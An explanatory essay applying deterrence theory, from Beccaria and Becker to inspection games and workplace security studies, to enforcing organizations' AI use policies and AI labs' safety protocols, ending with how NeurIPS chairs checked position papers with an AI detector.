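# Deterrence theory and the enforcement of organizations' AI safety rules

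## What deterrence means for an organization's AI rules

Deterrence means preventing people from breaking a rule by making them expect a penalty. The idea comes from the study of crime, but it applies wherever one party writes a rule and can penalize those who break it. Organizations now write two kinds of rules about artificial intelligence. An AI use policy sets out which AI tools an organization's members may use, for what work and with which data. A safety protocol is an AI lab's internal rule on how its staff train, test, contain, secure or release models. Many people follow such rules because they agree with them, or because everyone around them does. Deterrence is meant for everyone else, and for people who agree with a rule but may be tempted to break it when they are in a hurry.

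Suppose a financial adviser with a client meeting in an hour pastes the client's file into a public chatbot that her firm has not approved and asks for a summary. Fatchett (2026) raised this case in *ChatGPT does not know your client*, observing that most financial planning firms have an AI policy or are thinking about one, but far fewer have considered what happens when an adviser does this. The rule she broke protects the client's privacy and the firm's control over its own information. Consumer AI services may well store what users paste or use it to improve the product, according to ITPro's *You cannot manage what you do not know*. The firm can warn or dismiss the adviser, and the client can leave. A data protection regulator can also act, though normally against the firm.

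Suppose a team at an AI lab must test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, before the lab releases it. The test needs another week but the release date is Thursday, so the team ships the model without it. This rule protects people outside the lab, who would bear the harm and will probably never learn that the test did not happen. Managers can discipline the team, but a regulator can act only if a law covers the test, and customers or journalists can act only if they find out. The adviser's firm has good reason to penalize her breach because it stands to lose from it, whereas the lab gains an on-time release from the skipped test. The people who would have to penalize the team may also be the ones who set the release date.

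### How common AI use and AI rules are

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 2026 about 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day. A year earlier the figures were 45%, 23% and 10%, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports a similar total, with about 55% of workers having used AI on the job for at least one of 11 listed tasks.

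Rules have spread more slowly. In a poll of US workers that SurveyMonkey (2026) ran with the broadcaster CNBC in the third quarter of 2026, 55% said their employer had no official AI policy, 34% said AI use was optional, 6% said it was compulsory and 5% said it was banned. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) found that policies were more common. Of the organizations in that poll, 38% had a formal and comprehensive policy, up from 28% in 2025, another 30% had a limited one, and 25% had none. ISACA is a professional body for people who work in IT audit, security and governance, and it polled people in those jobs, whose employers are more likely than most to have a written policy. SurveyMonkey polled workers in general, some of whom may not know that their employer has a policy, and a policy they don't know about deters them no more than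 having none.

Estimates of rule-breaking vary even more widely, mostly because the questions differ. In a Deloitte survey of 25,000 British workers, almost one in ten had used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of (*UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds*, Claims Journal, 2026). Microsoft found that 71% of UK employees had used AI tools their employer had not approved, a figure that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre repeated in a warning (*NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, Infosecurity Magazine). *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) cites a share of 27% among US government professionals. Using AI tools for work outside the organization's approval and oversight is usually called shadow AI. Employees who use an unapproved tool break no rule if nobody has forbidden it. Much of the 71% is probably of that kind, and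 penalties for breaking rules cannot deter it.

### The theory and its terms

Cesare Beccaria, an Italian jurist, attacked the cruelty of European criminal justice in *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764). He argued that a punishment works if it harms the offender more than the offender expected to benefit from the crime. The calculation has to include how certain the punishment is and the loss of the expected gain. He called any harshness beyond that "superfluous, and therefore tyrannical".

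Beccaria wrote that punishment should stop the offender from doing further injury and "prevent others from committing the like offence". Criminologists now call these *specific deterrence* and *general deterrence*. A warning to the adviser may achieve specific deterrence. Dismissal removes her from the firm, so within the firm it can deter only her colleagues, and only if they hear of it. Employers tend to keep disciplinary matters confidential, which is fair to the employee but weakens general deterrence.

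Three properties of a penalty matter in the theory. *Certainty* is the probability that a breach is found and penalized. It is lower than the *chance of detection*, the probability that someone finds the breach, because organizations don't penalize every breach they find. If a firm notices one in five pasted client files and penalizes half of those, the chance of detection is 20% and certainty is 10%. *Severity* is how bad the penalty is for the person penalized, so dismissal is more severe for someone with a mortgage and a specialized trade than for someone with two job offers. *Celerity* is how soon the penalty follows the breach. Beccaria argued that the shorter the interval, the more firmly people associate the crime with the punishment. A message that appears while the adviser's file is still uploading has this advantage over an audit the following spring.

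People's decisions depend on *perceived certainty*, which is how likely they believe a penalty is. A firm that installs monitoring software without telling anyone raises the actual likelihood of a penalty but does not change perceived certainty, at least until the first warnings go out.

Penalties also differ in who imposes them. *Formal sanctions*, such as a warning, a lost bonus or dismissal, come from the organization. *Informal sanctions*, such as disapproval or a damaged reputation, come from other people. Informal sanctions can discourage people from following the rule as well as from breaking it. Colleagues may think less of an engineer who ships an untested model, but they may also think less of one who delays a launch to run the test.

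Two centuries after Beccaria, the economist Gary Becker put the argument into mathematics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people commit an offense if they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. He meant "offense" broadly, to include tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery, so a workplace rule is no great stretch. The value a person expects from an offense is

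p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is what the offense brings in, in money or satisfaction, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the probability of receiving it, and U is the value the person sets on any given outcome. With probability p the offender gets the gain less the punishment, and otherwise keeps the whole gain. Raising either p or f lowers the total.

The formula becomes simpler if the person neither likes nor dislikes risk, so that U just measures money. The expected value is then Y − p × f. Write b for the benefit, meaning Y less whatever the person would have got by keeping the rule, and s for the cost of the penalty to that person. The person breaks the rule when

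b > p × s

Suppose the chatbot saves the adviser time worth $60 to her, and a formal warning would cost her $3,000 in lost bonus and standing. She pastes the file if she thinks the chance of a penalty is 1%, which makes the expected cost $30, but not if she thinks it is 3%, which makes it $90. Her tipping point is the benefit b divided by the penalty s, which is 2% here. For ordinary office work, b is often about this small. In the U.S. Census Bureau survey, recent users most often said that a week's use of AI had saved them one to two hours.

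In this simple form, p and s are interchangeable, since a 1% chance of losing $3,000 deters as much as a 3% chance of losing $1,000. But most research finds that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity.

### What the condition assumes

The condition applies to a deliberate choice by someone who knows the rule and has some belief about p. Becker did not think this required perfect knowledge or fast calculation, and a vague sense that someone checks is enough. But some breaches involve no choice. The adviser may paste a long email thread without noticing the account numbers at the bottom, or the lab team may believe that another group ran the test. Raising p or s does little to prevent such slips beyond making people somewhat more careful. According to Fatchett, most staff who put client data into chatbots are not trying to break the rules.

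The other gap is ignorance of the rule, as in a case decided by a Beijing court. In July 2024 a legal officer at an insurance company uploaded a spreadsheet of internal audit findings, which she had compiled herself, to an outside AI platform to help her make slides. A month later the insurer dismissed her for a serious breach of its rules. The company had confidentiality rules and she had signed confidentiality agreements, but none of the rules expressly forbade outside AI tools and the company had given no training on them, according to 胡's *员工用AI辅助办公被辞退* (2026) in China Youth Daily. Her managers had even recommended such tools. The court overturned the dismissal and awarded her about 46,000 yuan, and the insurer lost its appeal, according to 央广网's *法治在线丨把数据表上传AI平台被辞退引发劳动争议 法院判了* (2026). She had little reason to connect the penalty for breaking the rules with this act, so even a very high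 p × s would not have stopped her.

In *Руководителя уволили за использование DeepSeek. С чем не стоит идти к ИИ*, the lawyers Булгаков and Правдин (2026) describe a Russian case that went the other way. An employer dismissed a woman for disclosing trade secrets, in part by uploading data to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and she lost in court. She had also forwarded the material to her private email, which is harder to explain as a misunderstanding about AI.

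Violations committed in haste are harder to analyze because they fall between a slip and a choice. Beccaria thought people commit great crimes in a burst of passion rather than deliberately, and regard the punishment as remote and improbable. He concluded that public punishment of small crimes makes a greater impression. A deadline can have a similar effect on a lab team, which may never stop to estimate p. The condition still has some predictive value for such a team, since a penalty that feels likely can come to mind unprompted, but it predicts less well than it does for someone who has time to think.

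### How an organization differs from a state

Deterrence theory has mostly dealt with enforcement by the state. An employer can watch more closely than the police can, because it owns the laptops, runs the network and can log every file that leaves. It loses that advantage when staff use their own devices. Ailie Murray, an employment lawyer quoted in Claims Journal, pointed out that employers may have no evidence when staff use a personal chatbot account on their own phones. Such cases do sometimes come to light. Gloucestershire Police, in England, dismissed a member of staff who had used AI against the force's rules and got around its blocked sites through personal accounts.

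An employer's worst penalty is dismissal, whereas a state can imprison people. This limit rules out a strategy that Becker derived from his model. Catching people costs more than threatening them, so if offenders cared only about the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few people and punish them very severely. Courts may limit an employer's penalties further, as the Beijing court did when it asked whether the upload was grave enough to justify the insurer's heaviest penalty.

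The ceiling matters most where the benefit is large. Say the members of the lab team value a punctual release at 100, in bonuses, share value and pride, and would suffer a loss of 50 from dismissal because rival labs would hire them within the month. Then b exceeds s, and they gain from skipping the test even if a penalty is certain. Beccaria's remark about losing the expected gain suggests a way out. If the lab withdraws the model whenever it discovers a skipped test, and the team loses what it gained, the condition becomes

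(1 − p) × b > p × s

and with the same numbers the breach stops paying once p passes two thirds. That is still a demanding level of certainty, but a lab can at least aim for it.

An organization can also change the work itself, which a state can seldom do. If the firm gives the adviser an approved tool that summarizes files nearly as well, b shrinks to the small difference between the two tools. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the National Cyber Security Centre expects shadow AI to persist because staff adopt new services faster than organizations can assess them and offer approved alternatives. Slow approvals therefore keep b high. The lab can go further and build release software that blocks any model without a recorded test result. The team then has no quick way to skip the test, though it could still run a careless one.

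Finally, unlike a police force dealing with burglars, an organization needs the cooperation of the people it may punish. It wants the adviser to keep serving clients, to say which tools she finds useful and to report when a file has gone to the wrong place. Martin Schirmbacher, a technology lawyer, doubts that a ban on unauthorized AI is practical. In the International Bar Association's *Mitigating the risks of ‘shadow AI’*, he recommended monitoring for unapproved tools together with an approval process that encourages staff to come forward early. Heavy penalties can undermine that process by giving staff a reason to hide what they use. The lab depends on its engineers even more directly. They write the tests, run them and record the results, so a skipped test may come to light only if one of them mentions it.

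## How far the evidence favors certain penalties over severe ones

The condition for a breach, b > p × s, gives certainty (p) and severity (s) equal weight. But Becker noted that people who had worked in the courts commonly believed that a change in the probability of punishment affects the number of offenses more than a change in the punishment does. He found no prominent theory that explained why, and he attributed the difference to offenders' attitudes to risk.

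A 10% chance of losing $3,000 and a 50% chance of losing $600 both have an expected cost of $300, so someone indifferent to risk finds them equally bad. A risk-averse person fears the 10% chance more, because losing $3,000 could mean missing a mortgage payment and losing $600 would not. A risk-seeking person would rather take the 90% chance of losing nothing, so the more likely, smaller loss deters them more.

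Becker's notation makes this exact. Raising p by 1% lowers the value of the offense in proportion to p × [U(Y) − U(Y − f)]. Raising f by 1% lowers it in proportion to p × f × U′(Y − f), where U′ is the harm of losing one more dollar. Certainty therefore has the larger effect when

[U(Y) − U(Y − f)] / f > U′(Y − f)

In Becker's model, offenders respond more to the certainty of a penalty than to its severity only if the last dollar of the penalty hurts them less than the average dollar does. This is true only of risk seekers. Becker therefore concluded that if offenders do respond more to certainty, they must be risk seekers, at least over the range of punishments in force.

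People can respond more to the certainty of a penalty than to its severity without enjoying gambling. The criminologist Daniel Nagin's explanation is that informal sanctions may hurt people far more than formal ones, and may begin as soon as someone is caught, whatever the formal penalty (Nagin, in *Deterrence*, develops the point for arrests). Suppose a financial adviser who is late for a meeting can save $60 worth of time by pasting a file against her firm's rules. She puts the chance of a penalty at 1.2%, and the penalty would be $2,000 in lost standing and $1,000 in lost bonus. Her expected cost is $36, so she pastes the file. If the firm doubles the lost bonus, the expected cost rises only to $48 and she still pastes it. If the firm instead doubles the chance of a penalty, the expected cost rises to $72 and she doesn't, because the higher chance applies to her lost standing as well as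 to the bonus, which is the only part of the penalty the firm can raise directly.

### When the enforcer reacts

Becker's model takes the probability of punishment, p, as given, but the people who check for violations also respond to incentives. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, called ignoring this the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy." Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the chance of rain, so deciding whether to take one is a problem about probabilities. Deciding whether to speed is a game between drivers and police, because police adjust to what drivers do.

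In a simple model called the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to break a rule and a compliance officer chooses whether to check. Suppose the breach is worth $60 to the employee and the penalty is $300. A check costs the officer's firm $20, always finds a breach if there is one, and saves the firm the $500 that a missed breach would cost. The employee breaks the rule if she expects checks less than 20% of the time, since 20% of $300 is $60. The officer checks if he thinks more than 4% of staff are breaking the rule, since 4% of $500 is $20. If breaches were more common than that, he would check everyone and the breaches would stop, but then he would stop checking and they would return. The only stable outcome, called a Nash equilibrium, is a 20% checking rate and a 4% breach rate, where neither side gains by changing its behavior alone.

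Now the firm doubles the penalty to $600. Staff become more careful, the officer's checks find nothing and he does fewer of them. The game settles again when he checks 10% of the time, because 10% of $600 is $60. The breach rate is still 4%. In general

checking rate = b / s

breach rate = k / r

where k is the cost of a check and r is what the firm gains by catching a breach. The size of the penalty doesn't appear in the second line at all. Tsebelis concluded that at equilibrium a harsher penalty changes how often the authorities enforce the law and leaves the frequency of crime as it was.

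The result assumes that the two sides choose at the same time, so the officer cannot commit to a checking rate in advance. It also assumes that each side has an all-or-nothing choice, and that the officer gains nothing from the penalty itself, so a larger one gives him no more reason to check. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, challenged the first two assumptions. They showed that penalties do affect crime if the officer moves first. If both sides move together, the result holds only when choices are discrete and the change in payoffs is small.

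In the example above, the firm saves money by committing to a checking rate in advance. When the officer decides case by case, the firm loses an average of $20 per employee, whether through missed breaches or the cost of checks. If the firm instead commits to checking slightly more than 20% of the time, nobody gains from a breach and the firm spends about $4 per employee. With the $600 penalty, it would need to check only slightly more than 10% of the time, at about $2 per employee. The more severe penalty makes deterrence cheaper here, but only if the firm keeps checking after the checks stop finding breaches.

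Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, built two further models, one in which each side lacks information about the other and one with more than two choices. Both reproduced his original result that the severity of a penalty does not affect offending. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in a note also titled *Crime and Punishment*, found that this result holds in some games and fails in others, depending on how the players' payoffs are linked. In *Does Punishment Matter?*, a refinement of the inspection game based mainly on British research, severity does affect offending, though less dependably than rewards for people who keep the law. Andreozzi (2004), in *Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game*, found that even when the inspector commits in advance, strengthening the inspector's incentive to enforce the rule makes breaches more frequent.

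Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, came closest to reconciling the two sides. He let people choose among several levels of spending on compliance, as a factory does with pollution controls, and kept the assumption that the inspector cannot commit to an inspection rate. Small changes in fines altered only the inspection rate, as Tsebelis had said. Large changes could alter which levels of compliance people chose between, as Hirshleifer and Rasmusen had said. Franckx also found that if checking is not worthwhile for the inspector even when it would catch the worst offender, the inspector never checks and nobody complies, whatever the fine. An AI lab may come close to this case if the manager who could check for a skipped safety test also wants the model released soon, and so gains little from finding that the test was skipped.

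Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested whether people behave as the game predicts. They had 196 people play 30 rounds in a computer laboratory at the University of Leipzig. Half could steal money from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect them. A theft gained 5 points, and the penalty for a detected theft was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. The theory predicted that the harsher penalty would cut inspections from 83% to 20% and leave thefts at 50%. Inspections fell by less than predicted, and thefts fell by more than inspections did. Rauhut and Junker argue that severity deters because people don't reason as far ahead as the theory requires. The result supports severe penalties, but the participants knew the exact penalty and learned after every round whether anyone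 had inspected them, and few employees know either of these things.

The formula for the breach rate also suggests that an organization can reduce breaches without changing penalties, by making checks cheaper. If automatic logging cut the cost of a check from $20 to $5, the breach rate in the example would fall from 4% to 1%.

### What crime research has measured

Researchers long struggled to test these ideas on real crime. In the 1960s and 1970s they mostly compared American states to see whether those that imprisoned more offenders, or imprisoned them for longer, had less crime. Becker relied on early studies of this kind, which covered seven felonies and usually found that the probability of punishment had a larger effect than its severity. Nagin explains that such comparisons cannot separate cause from effect, because crime rates also influence how states punish. They also mix deterrence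 with incapacitation, the prevention of crimes by keeping offenders locked up. Later studies followed states over time but measured the size of the prison population, which combines certainty and severity.

Nagin picks out five studies as convincing, three of which tested a sharp rise in severity and found no clear effect. In Richmond, Virginia, Project Exile sent people with a felony record who committed gun crimes to federal court, where sentences were much longer. Raphael and Ludwig saw no apparent deterrence when they compared the city's gun homicides with those of cities that had followed similar trends, and its adult homicide arrests with its juvenile ones. Lee and McCrary used individual crime histories from Florida, where offenders face adult courts from the age of 18. If harsher punishment deters, offending should drop abruptly at that birthday, but the drop was tiny and far from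 statistically significant. Hjalmarsson found that young American men raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points when they legally became adults, but she found no convincing evidence that they reported committing less crime.

Helland and Tabarrok did find a deterrent effect. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who already had two convictions for serious or violent felonies with 25 years or more in prison for another felony. They compared people with two such convictions to people with one who had been tried for a second but convicted of a lesser offense. Police arrested the first group about 20% less often. They estimated that the long sentences probably cost far more than preventing those crimes was worth.

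The fifth study most resembles an employer's situation. Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski ran a randomized trial of ways to make people pay overdue court fines. The near-certain prospect of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay, an effect they named "the miracle of the cells". Nagin points out that they did not name it the miracle of certainty. People paid because the consequence was both nearly certain and unpleasant, though it did not have to be harsh. This qualifies the claim in the US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) that the certainty of being caught is vastly more powerful than the punishment, since catching people achieves little if no consequence follows.

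The findings on policing agree better. Nagin's earlier survey of the field (Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence*) reports that studies of changes in police presence consistently find deterrent effects, whether cities hired more officers or deployed them differently, while lengthening already long sentences has at most a modest effect. He has since refined the usual principle, arguing that the certainty of apprehension, or being caught, deters more effectively than the severity of what follows. Being caught is only one step toward a penalty, though. A firm that finds 20% of breaches and penalizes half of them could double the chance that a breach is penalized either by finding twice as many or by penalizing every one it finds. The condition b > p × s treats the two reforms as equal, but Nagin sees no reason in principle why they should deter equally. Finding more breaches may deter more if employees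 lose their colleagues' respect just by being found out.

Nagin thinks that the deterrent effect of a sentence grows quickly at first and then flattens out, so that the first weeks in jail deter much more than the twentieth year does. The weak results for severity come from the flat part of that curve. Most organizations are near the steep part, choosing between doing nothing and giving a written warning or withdrawing someone's access to a tool. The crime evidence therefore gives them little reason to avoid introducing a modest penalty where there was none, but more reason to avoid moving from a final warning to instant dismissal.

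The speed of punishment has received much less attention. In a literature review, Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment as most important, its speed second and its severity last. Nagin is more doubtful about speed, partly because it is hard to measure. Delay also has an ambiguous effect in theory, because people like to postpone paying a fine but may prefer to get an unpleasant interview over with.

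The best-known attempt to make penalties swift and certain is HOPE, a probation program that began in Honolulu in 2004. Probationers had to take frequent random drug tests, and anyone who failed a test or missed an appointment went to jail almost at once, usually for a few days. *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) evaluated the program by randomly assigning 493 probationers to either HOPE or ordinary probation. Over the following year, the HOPE group failed far fewer drug tests, and police arrested 21% of them for a new crime, compared with 47% of the others, an unusually large difference for a criminal justice study.

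The Honolulu results for HOPE, a probation program built on swift, certain and mild penalties, were not repeated elsewhere. *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore et al., 2016) reports a trial with about 1,500 probationers in four counties, in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. HOPE made no significant difference to re-arrests overall, although the sites largely delivered the program as designed. Ordinary probation in Honolulu may have been unusually lax, so that HOPE changed more there than it could elsewhere. The Honolulu results may also have depended on the judge who created the program and personally warned each group of probationers. Swift, certain and mild penalties remain a reasonable design, but an organization that copies them cannot count on the Honolulu results, especially if it already deals with breaches fairly consistently.

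### What workplace research has measured

Since the 1980s, information security researchers have used deterrence theory to study employees who misuse computers or ignore security rules. These violations are much closer to breaches of an AI use policy than burglary is. Unfortunately, the results conflict, in places completely.

In *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse* (2009), D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta gave hypothetical scenarios to 269 computer users at eight companies. People who knew about security policies, training and monitoring expected penalties to be likelier and more severe. Perceived severity reduced their stated intention to misuse systems, but perceived certainty had no significant effect. A survey by Herath and Rao, also published in 2009, found nearly the opposite, according to the summary in *Exploring the Drivers of Content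 Entrepreneurs’ Compliance with Generative AI Policies* (2025). People who thought detection likely intended to comply, while people who expected a severe penalty intended to comply *less*. The same summary describes a survey about unapproved software, the forerunner of shadow AI, in which neither the certainty nor the severity of sanctions predicted whether people intended to use it. The excuse that their good work had earned them some latitude did predict it.

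Siponen, Soliman and Vance (2022), in *Common Misunderstandings of Deterrence Theory in Information Systems Research*, found that 26 of 67 empirical studies supported the idea that sanctions deter, 14 did not, and 27 supported it for some sanctions but not others. This count is crude because it records whether each result was statistically significant but not how large the effect was, so a small study that missed a real effect counts as evidence against one. They also argue that the field has borrowed the theory without its assumptions. Many researchers, for example, fail to separate general from specific deterrence, although seeing a colleague dismissed affects an employee differently from being warned personally. Siponen and colleagues reject the view, suggested by some researchers, that deterrence suits only malicious acts such as planting a virus, because several studies found that sanctions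 reduced harmless-seeming breaches such as personal web browsing at work.

Pooling the studies helps only a little, because Trang and Brendel's 2019 meta-analysis found that the effect of sanctions varied widely with context. *Should i really do that?* (Hengstler, Kuehnel and colleagues, 2023) cites the meta-analysis as showing that severity applies best to malicious breaches, and that certainty is more strongly linked to obeying a rule than to breaking it. An adviser who pastes a client's file to save time is not malicious, so on this reading the chance of a penalty should matter more to her than its size.

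Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences between people. Hengstler and colleagues surveyed 263 American employees at two points in time and estimated the effect of sanctions separately for people at different levels of compliance. Severe sanctions worked particularly well on the least compliant, formal sanctions worked on those in the middle, and informal ones worked on everybody. Aurigemma and Mattson (2017), in *Deterrence and punishment experience impacts on ISP compliance attitudes*, studied 239 employees of the US Defense Department and its rule against unauthorized USB drives. The effect of a threatened sanction on attitudes depended on whether the employee had received a penalty before or knew someone who had. Someone who has watched a colleague break a rule for years and then receive only a light penalty has learned that penalties are both unlikely and mild.

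Another problem, raised by Aurigemma and Mattson, is that most studies treat the effects of certainty and severity as additive, whereas in the theory they multiply. If employees think they will never be caught, a harsher penalty should change nothing, and a study of them will find that severity has no effect. In a firm where monitoring is obvious, the same study could find that only severity matters. D'Arcy and colleagues and Herath and Rao may therefore both be right about the people they surveyed.

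Very few researchers have observed what employees actually do. Siponen and colleagues found only one field experiment on real violations among the 84 articles they reviewed. *Nontechnical Deterrence Effects of Mild and Severe Internet Use Policy Reminders* (Shepherd and Mejias, 2016) describes another, which used the web logs of about 200 office workers at a service company in the American Midwest. A mild pop-up notice reminded staff that company systems were for business only. About a year later, a tougher notice told nearly the same staff that the IT department had been tracking web activity and that the company could revoke the computing privileges of anyone who abused the policy. Where they could, Shepherd and Mejias classified the sites that staff visited between 9 and 11 on Thursday mornings as work or nonwork. The table gives the nonwork share of the classified sites.

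| Notice | Before | Two days after | One week later | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 55% | 43% | 60% | 57% |
| Tougher | 72% | 39% | 50% | 59% |

The mild notice lost its effect within about a week. The tougher one produced a much bigger fall, and nonwork browsing was still 13 percentage points below its starting level at the last reading, though it was rising each week. This evidence is useful because it does not rely on self-reports. But the tougher notice mentioned both monitoring and a penalty, so it is unclear which of them worked. There was also no control group, and each starting figure comes from a single morning, so the 72% may have been an unusually high reading that would have fallen anyway. The clearest result is that the effect of one announcement wears off quickly. By the start of the second stage, staff were browsing more than they had been before the first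 notice.

### Studies of AI rules

Research on penalties for breaking AI rules is new and relies on what people say they intend to do. *Exploring the Drivers* uses interviews followed by a survey to study people in China who earn money by publishing content on social media, and who may use generative AI to mass-produce misleading posts or deepfakes. Creators who thought penalties were more certain, more severe or faster said they were more likely to follow AI rules, as did those who thought others expected them to. Certainty mattered less where this social expectation was strong. Creators who talked more with other creators thought penalties were more certain and faster, but not more severe, perhaps because they hear from one another who got caught and how soon.

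In another study, summarized in the creators' study, university students responded to scenarios about misusing ChatGPT. Students who expected a severe formal penalty said they were less likely to misuse it, as did those with strong moral objections. Students who accepted common excuses said they were more likely to. Severity is the only property of a penalty for which the summary reports an effect. This may be because a university's worst penalties, such as failing a course, are well known and do students serious harm. The two studies therefore don't settle whether certainty or severity matters more for AI rules. Their subjects also differ from employees, since creators answer to a platform and a regulator, and students have no deadlines set by an employer who also benefits from the AI.

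Stated intentions are useful because they show which penalties people have heard of, whether they believe anyone enforces a rule, and which groups take it seriously. A firm that finds its staff expect no penalty learns that perceived certainty is low before it spends money on monitoring. Researchers also use intentions because few employers will let outsiders study their records of violations, as Aurigemma and Mattson acknowledge.

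But such a survey can't show that raising a penalty would change behavior, because it compares different people at one moment. Those who mean to follow a rule may also be the ones who assume that the firm enforces it. Behavior can also shape beliefs about enforcement, since someone who has pasted client data into a chatbot for a year without trouble has good reason to think detection is unlikely. Stating an intention to comply on a questionnaire is easier than spending an extra hour complying when a client is due, and people tend to present themselves well, even anonymously. Measuring behavior instead of intention only partly solves these problems if the behavior is self-reported. Hengstler and colleagues waited between their two surveys so they could ask about conduct, but they still relied on respondents' own accounts.

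### Deterring companies

An AI lab that breaks its own safety protocol is more like a company that breaks a pollution rule than like a thief. Several people make the decision, the company gains from it, and no single employee may feel responsible. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016) combined 58 studies of efforts to deter corporate crime by companies and by individuals within them. Neither passing laws nor punishing offenders consistently deterred crime on its own. Regulation with regular inspections and some cooperation or education looked more promising, and using several measures together had the most dependable effect on both companies and individuals.

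The inspection studies loosely support certainty, because regular inspection raises the chance of detection, but they don't isolate its effect, since agencies that inspect regularly usually also advise, warn and fine. The studies also concern companies under an outside authority. When a lab enforces a protocol it wrote for itself, the inspectors work for the company they inspect, and both the cost of a check and the value of finding a breach depend on what the company's managers want.

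## Writing an AI rule whose breach can be proved

Before an organization can penalize an act, someone has to show that the act broke a rule. Certainty is therefore the product of three chances:

certainty = d × q × e

where d is the chance of detection, q is the chance that the organization can prove the act was a breach, and e is the chance that it penalizes a breach it has proved. Suppose the financial adviser's firm logs every file that leaves its network, so d is 100%, but its only rule is that staff must "use AI responsibly". She can reply that a quick summary for a client seemed responsible to her. If the charge would stick one time in a hundred, certainty is at most 1%. That is below the 2% at which she would stop pasting client files, even though the firm sees every one.

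Vague wording also discourages checking. In the inspection game, the breach rate settled at 4% when each catch was worth $500 to the firm. If vague wording means the firm can prove only half the breaches it finds, and it gains nothing from the rest, a catch is worth $250 on average and the breach rate settles at 8%.

The Beijing insurer knew of the upload but lost its case because it had no rule that expressly forbade the tool. The dispute over the wording of OpenAI's safety framework shows that AI labs have the same problem.

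### Testing a draft

A rule whose breach can be proved names an act that someone else could observe. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) points out that most AI rules at academic conferences concern how a person worked, while the usual enforcement tool, an AI detector, examines only the finished text. Someone who reviews a paper and then asks a chatbot to correct the English satisfies most of these rules. Someone who pastes the confidential paper into a public chatbot breaks them, even if they write every word of the review themselves. Yet a detector would be more likely to flag the first reviewer. A breach of a ban on uploading confidential papers is easier to prove than a breach of a ban on "delegating judgment", because an upload can leave a record.

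Two people judging the same case should also reach the same answer. The simplest way to test this is to write a dozen realistic cases and have two likely judges decide them separately, then rewrite the rule wherever they disagree. They would probably disagree about a reviewer who writes brief notes and has a model expand them into a full review. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia suggest listing such uses as a gray zone, where the organization asks for an explanation instead of imposing a penalty.

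The rule should also specify who must prove what, and how strong the proof must be. Weak evidence may justify a second look at a document but not a dismissal. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia want organizations to decide in advance what rate of false positives they will tolerate, and they show why knowing a detector's accuracy is not enough. Suppose a conference receives 20,000 papers, and its detector catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant papers. If 5% of authors broke the rule, it flags 800 violators and 190 innocent authors. If only 1% did, it flags 160 violators and 198 innocent authors, so most of the flagged authors are innocent.

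Finally, somebody has to keep a record. A finished text is the weakest evidence, the author's declaration adds some support, and a log from an approved tool may settle the question without any inference. Collecting more is not always better, since Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia warn that logging reviewers' keystrokes would replace one failure of governance with another. The accused person needs to see whatever the organization collects and have time to answer it.

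### The NeurIPS position papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has a track for position papers, which argue for a view. For 2026, the track's chairs required papers to be "substantially written by human authors", with AI used only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes to the main text". Authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. In June, NeurIPS (2026) explained why the chairs had stopped relying on those attestations.

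The chairs ran the submissions through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram divides a paper into passages, of 250 to 350 words by default, and flags each one it rates as more than 75% likely to contain AI-generated text. A paper's score is the share of its passages that Pangram flags. Of 969 submissions, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%. A paper could score 100% without being entirely AI-written, because Pangram might flag a long passage that contains only a little AI text. The chairs therefore repeated the analysis with passages of about 100 words, and the share of papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

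The share fell partly because the detector is less sensitive to short passages. When the chairs tested ten papers generated by ChatGPT, all ten scored 100% with the long passages, but only seven scored 90% or more with the shorter ones. If AI had written every high-scoring submission entirely, the share should have dropped to about 30% (70% of 42.7%), but it dropped much further. Ten papers give only a rough estimate, but many of the high scorers probably mixed AI passages with human ones. The rule didn't specify whether such a paper counts as "substantially" human-written.

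The chairs then tested twelve kinds of AI use on short passages from ten papers published in 2022, before ChatGPT. Two were diagnostic, such as leaving stray chatbot phrases in the text. They sorted the other ten by whether the rule allowed them:

| Status under the rule | Kinds of AI use |
|---|---|
| Clearly permissible | Proofreading; light copyediting |
| Borderline | Heavy copyediting; restructuring paragraphs; translation; alternating human and AI edits |
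| Clearly impermissible | Writing a passage from a one-sentence plan; changing claims or reasoning; writing an original passage; human touch-ups to an AI-written passage |

Pangram flagged the clearly impermissible uses and none of the permissible ones. But the chairs drew up this list after the papers had arrived, so authors who had used a model to restructure their paragraphs could not have known that the chairs would call this borderline. The chairs could have put the same list in the call for papers with almost no effort.

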